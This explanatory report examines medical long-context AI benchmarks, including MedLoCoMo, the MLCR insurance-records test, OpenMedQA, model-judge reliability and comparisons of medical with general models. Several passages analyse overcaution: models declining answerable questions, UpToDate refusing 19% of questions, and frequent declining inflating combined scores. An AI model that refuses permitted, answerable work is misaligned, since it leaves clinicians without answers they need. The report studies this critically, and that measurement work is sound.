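The same Qwen model wrote all 17,892 questions, and answers can be no longer than ten words. Half of the questions are about a single admission. Each admission has two questions that can be answered from that admission's conversation and one that cannot. The other 8,946 questions span several admissions and ask how a condition progressed, how two admissions compare or how often something happened. A third of these are unanswerable too. Of the questions that span admissions, 59% involve two, 28% three and 13% four or more.

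Human reviewers compared about 50 MedLoCoMo conversations with the original records and checked about 300 questions, and every one passed. With samples of this size, a perfect result is compatible with faults in up to about 6% of the conversations and 1% of the questions. The result also looks a little too good, because physicians at Stanford judged only 92% of automatically generated answers consistent with the patient's record and 90% complete. MedLoCoMo lists audits by clinicians as future work, which suggests that its reviewers were not clinicians. Automated checks covered the full set, but they can more easily confirm that an answer cites a valid admission than that it is medically correct.

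### One admission or several

The table shows the percentage of answerable questions that six general models got right and the percentage of unanswerable questions that they declined to answer. All the medical models tested also scored lower on answerable questions when the evidence spanned several admissions.

| Model | Right: one admission | Right: several | Declined: one admission | Declined: several |
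|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4% | 39.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.8% | 31.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 44.6% | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.4% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.0% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.8% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.1 received the same history for both kinds of question, so length cannot explain its drop from 88.4% to 39.9%. Missed facts alone don't seem to explain it either. If GPT-5.1 handled each admission correctly 88.4% of the time, the formula above predicts about 78% for two admissions, 69% for three and 61% for four. For this mix of questions, its overall score should have been a little over 70%.

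Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions. For a single admission, the researchers showed the Qwen model a sample question that gives the dates of the stay. If most single-admission questions do the same, a model can use the dates to find the right part of the record. A question about how often something happened may require it to check all 30 admissions. GPT-5.1 got 34.1% of these frequency questions right, compared with 45.1% of those about how a condition progressed. Comparison questions may also have more than one reasonable answer, which makes a ten-word reference answer hard to match.

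A good control would be to give the model only the admissions that contain the evidence. If GPT-5.1 still scored about 40%, it would be having trouble combining the evidence, or the questions would be flawed. If it scored 75%, its main problem would be finding the evidence. MedLoCoMo has only a rough substitute for this control, in which a keyword search selected the admissions for Gemma 3 27B. The model's score rose from 44.0% to 55.1% on questions about one admission, but only from 23.8% to about 27.5% on questions about several. Having less irrelevant text clearly helped with the single-admission questions. The small gain on the others could mean that combining evidence is harder than finding it, but the search may also have missed one of the admissions that the model needed.

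### When the answer is not there

In LongHealth's third task, the tester replaces all of the patient's documents with other patients' documents and adds the option "Cannot be answered". A model that answers anyway has either failed to detect that the patient's documents are missing or made something up. This is a fairly easy test of abstention because none of the patient's documents are there.

MedLoCoMo's unanswerable questions are harder because the record covers the patient and lacks only the detail needed to answer. The Qwen model wrote them to resemble ordinary questions, with a small change that makes them unanswerable from the record. For the enoxaparin patient, such a question might be "Why did the doctors stop the enoxaparin?" when they never stopped it.

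Abstention scores are only informative alongside scores on the answerable questions, because a model that always declined would score 100% on the unanswerable ones. When questions spanned several admissions, the share of unanswerable questions that Gemma 3 12B correctly declined rose from 10% to 71%, but its score on the answerable ones fell from 44% to 23%. The model may simply have declined more often on these questions, whether or not the record contained the answer, and probably didn't become much better at noticing missing evidence.

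A greater tendency to decline questions could explain why Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.1 both did worse than Qwen3.5-9B on answerable questions about several admissions. The two larger models declined about nine in ten unanswerable questions, while Qwen3.5-9B declined about four in ten. If the larger models were also cautious about answerable questions, they would have lost marks, because "not answerable" is graded as wrong when an answer exists. A combined score for both kinds of question would not show this effect. The researchers could test this explanation by counting how often each model declined an answerable question.

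### Invented conversations and real records

MedLoCoMo's conversations allow the exam to be shared without publishing the hospital notes, but they change the reading task. Real notes contain abbreviations, tables and paragraphs copied from earlier notes. A conversation in which a doctor explains everything to a patient is probably easier to follow. But facts that a real record repeats many times may appear only once in the conversations, which would make them harder to find. The researchers acknowledge that the conversations may differ from real ones in wording and flow, but nobody has measured the effect by asking the same questions about the original notes.

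The researchers favoured patients with the most admissions because they wanted long histories. People who have been in hospital 30 times are often seriously or chronically ill, and their records may repeat the same few problems with small changes, which makes admissions easy to confuse. The results are useful for judging how a model might handle such patients' records, but they probably exaggerate the difficulty of handling the records of someone who has been in hospital twice.

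More typical patients can have long records too. Cahoon and colleagues chose their Stanford patients to be representative, and the median patient had 400 notes. Of the 68 patients, 65 had more than 50,000 tokens of notes. The questions are ones a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, and 232 of the 508 require evidence from more than one source. A typical answer contains five facts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the expected facts on average when given as many recent notes as its context window could hold.

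Claude's 78% sounds much better than GPT-5.1's 39.9% on MedLoCoMo, but Cahoon and colleagues give credit for each fact, while each MedLoCoMo answer is either right or wrong as a whole. If Claude had a 78% chance of including each of five facts independently, it would include all five about 29% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since some answers will be complete and others will miss several facts at once.

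Some of Claude's errors also came from notes it never saw, rather than from misreading. Some records were far too long for any context window, with evidence as much as 7.2 million tokens back, so the oldest notes were left out. When the researchers instead chose notes with a search by meaning, models generally included at least as many of the expected facts while reading 69% fewer tokens on average. The models rarely made things up. In a sample of answers from all of them, 99.2% of the facts were faithful to the record. The main problem was omitted facts, which a doctor who hasn't read the record may not notice.

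## How should answers be scored?

Scoring methods differ in which mistakes they punish, so the choice of method can change which model comes first. Suppose the reference answer in the enoxaparin case is "70 mg once a day", and four models answer in their own words:

| Answer | Exact match | Word overlap | A doctor's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mg once a day | Right | 1.00 | Right |
| 70 mg every 24 hours | Wrong | 0.44 | Right |
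| 70 mg twice a day | Wrong | 0.75 | Double the right daily amount |
| A reduced dose because of the kidneys | Wrong | 0.00 | True, but too vague to order |

Exact match accepts only the reference wording. Word overlap gives partial credit for words shared with the reference, but here it scores an answer that gives an overdose well above a correct one. If the exam had asked for an option letter, all four answers would have been unusable. The main alternative is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's free-text answers, and a good one should roughly agree with the doctor.

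### Option letters and guessing

Option letters are cheap to mark and leave nothing to opinion, but a model that knows nothing still gets some of them right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share c of the questions and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its score is p = c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives the usual correction for guessing:

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing reduces a score of 60% to 50% if there are five options, 46.7% if there are four and 40% if there are three. BioBERT's 36.7% on MedQA in 2020 falls to 15.6%. The correction can't change the order of models on one exam with a fixed number of options, because it rescales every score in the same way. It is useful for comparing exams with different numbers of options, or a multiple-choice score with a free-text one. Corrected scores are usually still too high, because a model that can rule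 out two options, or spot a carelessly written one, does better than random guessing.

HuatuoGPT-II scored 4.73% on the 2024 Chinese exam, where it often broke the answer format. Correcting for guessing among four options would turn that into −27%, which is meaningless as a measure of knowledge. Testers should therefore report three counts: right, wrong and unusable. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and gives no usable letter on the other 25, its score is 60% of all questions but 80% of those it answered. The second figure may overstate the model's ability, because it may have failed to answer the hardest questions. With all three counts, readers can see that better formatting could have raised the score to anywhere between 60% and 85%, and a hospital can see whether it needs a better prompt or a better model.

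Some exams for people instead deduct 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank, so a blind guess earns zero on average, the same as a blank. If a candidate answers every question, the result equals the corrected score above. Under this rule, a model that answers "I can't tell" would at least score better than one that gives a wrong dose.

### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match works well when there is only one reasonable way to write the answer, as with a drug code, but badly when the answer is a sentence. *MedLoCoMo*, the test built from about thirty hospital admissions per patient, uses a version of it to score unanswerable questions. The model's whole answer must match an accepted phrase, such as "cannot be determined", apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. If the question is why the doctors stopped the enoxaparin, "They never stopped it" is a better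 reply than "cannot be determined", but it would probably fail. MediPhi and Lingshu-32B scored 0.0% on these questions. They may have tried to answer every one, or they may sometimes have declined using phrases that weren't accepted.

Numerical answers can be scored by combining a model judge with a simple program. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes this approach for a data-analysis exam. The judge marks every answer, but the program passes any answer that equals the reference number in the same units and at the requested precision, even if the judge failed it. The program cannot fail an answer. This method would suit dose questions well.

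Testers usually measure word overlap with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer. Recall is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Without the article "a", "70 mg twice a day" has four words and shares three with the reference, so precision and recall are both 3/4 and F1 is 0.75. "70 mg every 24 hours" has five words and shares two, so precision is 2/5, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.44. The formula gives "twice" the same weight as "day".

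The choice of scoring method can change a ranking. On the answerable questions in *MedLoCoMo*, Qwen3.5-27B beat GPT-5.1 by 26.1 to 21.1 on F1, but a model judge marked 64.2% of GPT-5.1's answers correct and 56.1% of Qwen3.5-27B's. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, so GPT-5.1 may have scored lower because its answers were longer than the references or used different words.

### MedQA without its answer options

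Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2025), in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*, turned the closed-book MedQA exam into a free-text one called OpenMedQA. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to rewrite 1,272 of the 1,273 questions so that they made sense without options; the remaining question needed an image. The text of the right option became the reference answer, and DeepSeek-R1 also judged the responses.

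Every model scored lower without the options, by 6.6 to 29.8 percentage points. Some drop was inevitable, because a model can't score 25% on free-text questions by guessing. The third column below shows the published scores corrected for guessing.

| Model | MedQA | MedQA, corrected for guessing | OpenMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7% | 51.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% |
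| Aloe-Beta 8B | 64.7% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.7% | 73.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.9% | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| Aloe-Beta 70B | 79.7% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 76.6% | 75.9% |

Guessing could account for all of Aloe-Beta 8B's drop and nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's, but only about 12 of the 30 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost. The rest may come from clues in the options or from rewriting the questions. A question about the most likely diagnosis can have one best answer among four options but several defensible answers without them, and the judge had only one reference answer.

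DeepSeek-R1's small drop is the least trustworthy result because the same model wrote the questions and graded the answers, including its own. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues acknowledge that using it as the judge may have biased the result.

### When measures disagree

AlMannaa and colleagues, who tested four models on hospital records, scored the free-text answers in several ways. A language model graded correctness from 1 to 5. A smaller language model estimated the probability that one text follows logically from another (entailment). BERTScore measured how closely the answer resembled the reference in meaning.

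The ranking of the two large models depended on which of these measures was used. When the models had the full record on EHRNoteQA, whose questions often need several notes, QwQ 32B led Qwen2.5 32B by 3.9 points on judged correctness but trailed by 3.0 points on entailment and 0.4 on BERTScore. AlMannaa and colleagues report that QwQ's advantage was statistically significant only for correctness. On the other two measures, their resampling results favour Qwen2.5 32B, which did at least as well as QwQ in 95.7% of resamples on entailment and 99.8% on BERTScore.

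One suggestion is that QwQ adds correct details that are missing from the reference answer. The judge's instructions allow compatible extra information, while the other two measures penalise it. This is plausible, but the instructions are contradictory. They tell the judge to take off marks only for contradictions and errors, and a few lines later to do so for missing information, so a judge could reasonably follow either rule.

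BERTScores also fall within a narrow range, even for very different answers. On EHRNoteQA, giving Qwen2.5 32B the full record instead of no notes raised its average grade from the judge by 67 points out of 100, but raised its BERTScore only from 66.6 to 81.5.

Some disagreements come from the reference answers. In one case, a stomach infection led to severe dehydration, which damaged the patient's kidneys. The reference answer gives the infection as the cause of the kidney damage, but dehydration would be an equally sensible answer. In another, the entailment model marked "no risk" as conflicting with the reference answer, "low acute risk". AlMannaa and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to wording, but a clinician might well see a real conflict, since a patient at low risk may still need watching.

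### A benchmark of insurance claims records

Wisedocs, a company that makes software for reviewing medical insurance claims, built a test in which each answer has to be both correct and complete. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* introduced it in summer 2026 as the Medical Long Context Reasoning benchmark, or MLCR. It has ten invented cases of about 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, each made up of 50 to 150 summaries of medical visits. There are 250 questions in six tiers:

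| Tier | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Easy | When and how did the injury happen? |
| Medium | How many operations has the patient had? |
| Hard | What was the longest gap in treatment? |
| Expert | Why has the patient been unable to return to work? |
| Compound | What operations did the patient have, and how much physiotherapy followed? |
| Compound with missing information | Which drug did the patient take, and what did a specialist say, when the record mentions no specialist? |

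In the last tier, the model has to answer half of the question and indicate that the record doesn't contain the answer to the other half, so a model that always answers or always declines fails.

Wisedocs also mixed irrelevant forms into the cases, such as insurance claims and vehicle inspection reports filled in with details of invented people. A program placed the forms at random positions, but every model received the same forms in the same places. The forms lowered scores only slightly, and mostly for smaller models with reasoning turned off. Wisedocs plans to use more misleading material in future, which should be a harder test. In a closer look at one small Gemini model, accuracy was lowest on the shortest cases, so case length is a poor guide to difficulty.

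Three model judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compared each answer with a reference answer that people had checked. Each judge voted on accuracy and completeness, and the majority decided. Before the judges saw the answers, a program rejected any that were more than three times as long as the reference. Without such a limit, a model could raise its completeness score by copying long passages from the record. But the limit also excluded good answers that were wordy, so Wisedocs raised it to five times the reference length in August 2026. Some answers had been as much as 75 times as long as the reference.

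Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* describes the August revision, which also corrects a more serious fault. The original instructions listed a missing detail among the reasons to mark an answer inaccurate. Under the revised rules, accuracy depends only on whether anything in the answer is wrong, and completeness depends on whether anything important is missing. A complete answer has to include each step of the reasoning and evidence as specific as the reference answer's, though it can cite different visits. It also has to mention important gaps in the record, for example that nobody documented a formal refusal of surgery.

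### Accurate but incomplete

Artificial Analysis now runs the test independently, using 60 private questions from the expert and compound tiers and asking each one three times. An answer passes only if at least two of the three judges each find it both complete and accurate. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* leaderboard had these leaders in November 2026:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
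| Pass rate | Claude Fable 5.2, 43.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 41.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 41.7% |
| Completeness | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, 63.3% | Claude Fable 5.1, 61.1% |
| Accuracy | GPT-6.2 Sol, 98.9% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 98.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 96.7% |

A different model leads on each measure. GPT-6.2 Sol's answers almost never contradicted the record, but it is not among the top three for completeness, so at least 38.9% of its answers must have left out something important. Its pass rate can't be above 41.7%. Wisedocs reported the same pattern in August for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers were accurate 93.7% of the time but complete only 33.9% of the time.

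A cautious answer scores well on accuracy because it makes fewer claims that could be wrong. In the enoxaparin case, "The patient's kidney function affects the dose" and "The patient has a clot" are both accurate, but neither is enough for the doctor to know what to order. A clinician can trust what a highly accurate answer contains, and has less need to search the record for missing information if the answer is also highly complete. Of the three scores, the pass rate comes closest to measuring how often a clinician could use the answer as it stands. The best model failed more than half of these questions, which are the hardest in the set.

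The current accuracy rule counts only claims that contradict the record as errors, whereas Wisedocs' August rules also counted claims that the record doesn't support. Suppose a model writes that the doctors chose enoxaparin because the patient dislikes tablets, and the record contains nothing about tablets. The claim is invented but doesn't contradict the record, so a judge that follows the current rule literally wouldn't count it as an error.

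Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the opposite weakness. Its answers were complete in 64.8% of attempts but passed in only 41.7%, so more than a third of its complete answers failed. Most of these probably contained an error, but others may have failed because of how the judges' votes are combined. Suppose one judge finds an answer complete and accurate, a second finds it only complete, and a third finds it only accurate. Two of the three judges then consider it complete and two consider it accurate, but it fails because only one judge found it both.

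The August results contain a similar discrepancy. The version of Claude Opus 5 with the highest completeness score gave complete answers 86.1% of the time and accurate answers 88.6% of the time. At least 74.7% of its answers should therefore have been both (86.1 + 88.6 − 100), yet no version of Opus 5 passed more than 59.4%. Wisedocs explains that a model can do well on both measures without passing both on the same answer, but that can't explain the whole gap, because 74.7% already assumes the smallest possible overlap. The separate percentages seem to cover only the answers that reached the judges, so the length limit probably removed many of the others. Split votes may also explain some of the gap.

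The best pass rate has fallen from 64.4% in August to 43.9%, but this does not mean that models got worse, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the judges and the rules. The current rules have no stated length limit. Answers should have one paragraph for each part of the question, unless the question specifies a format. Small gaps on the current leaderboard also mean little. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4 of 180 attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

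### One score for answering and declining

*MedLoCoMo* combines answering and declining by averaging over questions. It has 11,928 answerable questions and 5,964 unanswerable ones, so the combined score is:

score = (2/3) × answerable questions right + (1/3) × unanswerable questions declined

| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
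| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.4% | 38.8% | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.1% | 92.3% | 68.1 |

Qwen3.5-9B answered about 270 more questions correctly than the larger model, but it also failed to decline about 3,200 more questions that had no answer, and it finished 16 points behind. Given those results, most doctors would surely prefer the larger model.

However, which model scores higher overall depends on the mix of questions. The smaller model scores 2.3 points higher on answerable questions and 53.5 points lower on unanswerable ones, so the two would tie if unanswerable questions made up 2.3 / (2.3 + 53.5), or about 4%, of the test. Below that share, the smaller model would win. The test's designers chose to make a third of the questions unanswerable. The proportion in a real clinic is probably different and would vary with who is asking and how well they know the patient.

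A model that replied "not answerable" to every question would score 33.3, higher than six of the thirteen models tested. *MedLoCoMo* warns that frequent declining can raise the combined score even when a model is poor at finding answers. Reporting the two percentages separately would be more useful. Wrong answers to answerable questions could also be split into false statements and unnecessary refusals, because a false statement can harm a patient directly, while an unnecessary refusal mostly wastes a doctor's time.

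### How reliable are model judges?

Judge models can differ widely even with the same instructions. In Wisedocs' tests, Claude Opus tended to reward answers that got the overall clinical account right, GPT-5.5 penalised small omissions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was usually in between. After Wisedocs rewrote the instructions, agreement on accuracy rose from 12.9% to 62.3% between Claude and GPT, and from 12.5% to 47.9% between Gemini and GPT.

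It is unclear what these percentages measure. Two judges who tossed coins would give the same yes-or-no verdict half the time, so plain agreement of 12.9% would be extraordinarily low. Wisedocs may have chosen a sample of especially contentious answers, or it may have used a measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, then:

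kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa has the same form as the correction for guessing, with chance agreement in place of 1/k. The correction matters most when nearly all answers pass. If two judges each approved a random 95% of answers, they would agree 90.5% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

Wisedocs tested its judges' consistency by having them mark 36 answers ten times each. The verdicts were mostly stable, with some variation in Claude's verdicts on accuracy, but a judge can be consistently wrong. AlMannaa and colleagues compared three judges and found hundreds of answers on which two of them differed by at least half the scale. They chose Qwen2.5 32B, partly because it least often gave a high grade to an answer that the entailment model classified as a contradiction. Agreement between two programs is weak evidence that either is right. Qwen2.5 32B was also one of the models tested,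 although it graded QwQ's answers above its own.

Using judges from several companies reduces the risk of favouritism. The current MLCR panel is Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, so no company's judge can pass an answer by itself. Artificial Analysis looked for favouritism in a similar panel on a legal test and found little.

Scores also depend on what the judge is given. In *MedLoCoMo* and in AlMannaa and colleagues' study, the judge gets the question, the model's answer and the reference, but not the record, so it can't check a true detail that the reference leaves out. The MLCR judges also get the record, which has taken priority over the reference since August. This is fairer, but it requires the judges to read up to 64,000 tokens, which is the same ability the exam tests. In the enoxaparin case, a judge that missed this morning's weight could approve a dose based on the weight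 from three years ago. Wisedocs found that Claude Opus 4.8 often approved answers with the right general story and wrong details, so it told the judges to check every date, visit number and conclusion separately.

There is much less evidence on whether model judges agree with clinicians. *MedLoCoMo* reports that several judges and human reviewers made completely consistent decisions, but it gives no figures and does not say that the reviewers were clinicians. Wisedocs calibrated its judges on answers that people had checked, but also reports no rate of agreement with clinicians. A proper check would have at least two clinicians independently mark the same answers as the judge, because clinicians also disagree with one another, and a judge can hardly agree with them more often than they agree among themselves. The sample would need plenty of wrong answers, because if 98.9% of the answers were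 accurate, a judge that approved everything would agree with the clinicians 98.9% of the time.

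## Can open-book exams rank medical and general models fairly?

An exam can rank two models correctly without showing why one is better. On *MedLoCoMo*, the test built from about thirty hospital admissions per patient, GPT-5.1 got a combined score of 72.8, compared with 38.2 for the best medical model, MedGemma-27B. That gap matters to a hospital choosing between them. But the models come from different companies, GPT-5.1 is almost certainly much larger, and its context window holds 400,000 tokens against MedGemma's 128,000. Any of these differences could have produced the gap, so it isn't evidence that medical training made MedGemma worse.

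Medical models are also often built from outdated general models. To isolate the effect of medical training, testers need to compare a medical model with the general model from which it was made. The two have the same size, split text into tokens in the same way, and usually have the same context window. The 2024 paper that claimed medical training harms reading compared eleven models, but they included no such pair.

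### Matched pairs on patient records

AlMannaa and colleagues tested the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 7B and the model it came from, Qwen2.5 7B, on the same hospital records. They randomly resampled the questions 5,000 times and counted how often the medical model did not score higher. The table shows the results on free-text questions when the models had the full record.

| Exam and measure | HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Resamples in which HuatuoGPT-o1 did not lead |
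|---|---|---|---|
| EHRNoteQA, judged correctness | 75.4 | 76.3 | 79.4% |
| EHRNoteQA, entailment | 54.1 | 52.9 | 21.8% |
| EHRNoteQA, BERTScore | 79.8 | 81.1 | 100% |
| EHR-DS-QA, judged correctness | 69.9 | 70.2 | 56.9% |
| EHR-DS-QA, entailment | 65.6 | 68.6 | 89.8% |
| EHR-DS-QA, BERTScore | 78.9 | 80.8 | 99.96% |

AlMannaa and colleagues call the two models statistically indistinguishable. That is fair for correctness and entailment, but they tested only whether the medical model was better. On BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference answer, Qwen2.5 did at least as well in every resample on one exam and in all but two on the other. A test in the opposite direction would have shown Qwen2.5 to be significantly better. But the gaps are under 2 points and may reflect the style of the answers more than how well the models read the text. The prompt asked for a short, single-sentence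 answer, and a longer one would be less similar to the reference even if it was correct.

Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none. On EHRNoteQA, HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 0.9 points lower than Qwen2.5 on correctness, and the resampling result implies a standard error of about 1.1 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in Qwen2.5's favour to a little over 1 point in HuatuoGPT-o1's, so a small effect in either direction is possible but a large one is unlikely, at least on this exam.

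The two models also differ in more than their medical training. HuatuoGPT-o1 reasoned before answering, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, while Qwen2.5 answered directly. The researchers also sampled HuatuoGPT-o1's words with some randomness but always took Qwen2.5's most likely next word. HuatuoGPT-o1's training covered both medicine and reasoning, so a benefit from one could have hidden harm from the other.

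Even the order of the two models can depend on what is being ranked. On RadQA, which asks questions about radiology reports, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Qwen2.5 were nearly level with the full record, at 63.9 and 62.6. With no text at all, they scored 25.1 and 39.1. HuatuoGPT-o1 thus achieved 52% of its available improvement, the gap between its no-text score and 100, while Qwen2.5 achieved 39%. This is weak evidence that the medical model read the reports better, because no-text scores on free-text questions depend heavily on how often a model guesses.

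### The same medical family at two sizes

*MedLoCoMo* provides two more pairs, because Google built its MedGemma models from Gemma 3. The table gives the percentage of answerable questions that each model got right and the percentage of unanswerable ones it declined.

| Model | Right: all | Right: one admission | Right: several | Declined: all | Declined: one admission | Declined: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
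| Gemma 3 27B | 33.9% | 44.0% | 23.8% | 53.0% | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 25.1% | 37.2% | 12.9% | 64.6% | 56.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 15.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 22.7% | 28.7% | 16.7% | 9.8% | 7.9% | 11.7% |

The 27B medical model got fewer answerable questions right than its general counterpart but was better at declining unanswerable ones. The 4B medical model was better than its counterpart at both. The 4B results suggest that medical training doesn't always damage long-context understanding, and the 27B results suggest that it doesn't always help.

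Caution might partly explain why MedGemma 27B scored lower than Gemma 3 27B. On questions about one admission, MedGemma's rate of declining unanswerable questions was 23 percentage points higher, and it may have wrongly declined some answerable ones too. But caution doesn't explain the gap on questions about several admissions. The two models declined almost exactly the same share of unanswerable questions there, yet MedGemma got only about half as many answerable ones right. It did especially badly on questions about how often something happened, getting 10.0% right compared with Gemma 3's 24.0%.

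The smaller model led by 7.3 points on questions about a single admission, but by only 0.8 on questions about several admissions. Medical training may have helped it understand what it found without helping it connect facts across a long history. However, both 4B models did so badly on the questions about several admissions that a difference would have been hard to detect.

*MedLoCoMo* includes other medical models, such as Lingshu-32B, which got 24.8% of the answerable questions right, compared with 56.1% for Qwen3.5-27B. It doesn't include the general models that these medical models were built from, so the scores can't show how medical training affected performance.

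### Results that favour medical models

Some comparisons favour medical training, but most of them don't test long reading. In Bayarri-Planas and colleagues' free-text version of MedQA, Aloe-Beta beat Llama 3.1, the general model it was built on, by 19 points at 8 billion parameters and by 4.5 points at 70 billion. That exam was closed-book, so the medical models' lead may reflect greater medical knowledge or answers better suited to the judge's scoring.

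*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares MedGemma with Gemma 3 models of the same size on general tests, including MMLU Pro, and reports only minor losses. This is evidence that medical training doesn't erase general abilities. But MMLU Pro consists of short questions, so a model could keep its score while getting worse at finding a patient's weight in a 150-page record.

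Comparisons without a matched model can also make medical training look more effective than it is. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to 80.2% for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did well on multiple-choice questions and on classifying specific disorders, but less well on writing management plans, where it scored 81.7% compared with about 96% for the best general models. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma-27B often came second, unlike the other medical models. These results make MedGemma attractive to a hospital that wants a small model, but they don't show how much of its performance came from medical training and how much was already there in Gemma 3.

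### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

The best-known comparison of medical and general AI tested finished products. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two tools sold to clinicians with three general models. The tools were OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions with references to the literature, and UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher of the reference work doctors used in the ABIM trial. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version with newer general models and ratings by doctors.

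The published study used 500 MedQA questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with marking points written by physicians. It also added a third part with 100 questions that clinicians had typed into a GPT-based assistant at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. Twelve doctors rated the replies without knowing which system had written them, and three of them scored each one from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The first two columns of scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the doctors' ratings come from the study's *Peer Review File* (2026).

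| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models did better in all three parts, but by very different margins. On MedQA, Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, a difference too small to mean anything. The HealthBench gaps are large, but reviewers of the first version rightly objected that OpenAI wrote the test and that an OpenAI model was the only judge. The researchers replaced that judge with a panel of the three general models they were testing. Between the two versions, OpenEvidence's score fell from 74.3 to 62.6 and UpToDate's from 75.2 to 61.3. The tools may have changed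 in the meantime, but the new judges more likely explain drops that large. The gap between the medical tools and the general models remained.

The doctors' ratings are the most convincing evidence, because the questions had never been public, so no model could have trained on them, and all twelve doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The doctors agreed much less about individual replies, although 89% to 95% of paired ratings were within one point. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how often the systems gave harmful or invented information.

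Part of the gap may come from how the answers were written. OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity, at 2.84. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, interviewed in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), expected doctors to prefer the general models because they are more fluent and conversational. UpToDate also refused 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, which could explain some of its low rating, depending on how the doctors marked refusals. And since the clinicians had originally put these questions to a GPT assistant, they may have chosen ones that suit a general chatbot and used a reference work for others, such as checking a drug dose.

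Spichak reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had sought access to its system for an in-house product. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, said that they had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required and stood by the results. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat general models, but the company had helped to collect the data and had paid the doctors who rated the answers. One of the journal's reviewers pointed to NOHARM, a safety test on which a specialised system narrowly beat the best general model.

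### Why it doesn't test reading

The study can't settle whether medical models read long documents worse than general models do. Nobody gave the systems a guideline or patient record containing the answer. According to the *Peer Review File*, the general models had search tools switched on, and the clinical tools searched their own sources. The exam was therefore neither open-book nor closed-book in the usual sense, because each system's score depended on what it found as well as on how well it used it.

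Clinical tools such as OpenEvidence also combine a language model with a search system, hidden instructions and rules about what to refuse. The companies don't disclose which language models they use. If a tool were built on a general model, medical training wouldn't explain why it lost. Its search might have fetched the wrong page, or its instructions might have made its answers too terse. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell why the tools did worse, and suggest poor retrieval as one possible cause.

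The comparison is still useful to a hospital, which buys the whole product and needs to know how it performs. A test of reading would instead give every system the same patient record and prevent them all from searching elsewhere.

### What has to be the same

Giving every model the same text and question is the obvious requirement. The rest of the set-up can matter just as much.

The same prompt may suit one model better than another. In MedOdyssey, Fan and colleagues tested two models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Both scored close to zero on almost everything, partly because they couldn't produce the required data format. Testers could adapt the prompt to each model, but then a low score may only mean that they tried less hard with that model. A sensible compromise is to try the same number of prompts on each model, using practice questions that don't appear in the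 exam.

The answer format needs similar care. Testers can count format errors separately and give every model one chance to restate its answer in the required form, as hospital software might do with an unusable reply.

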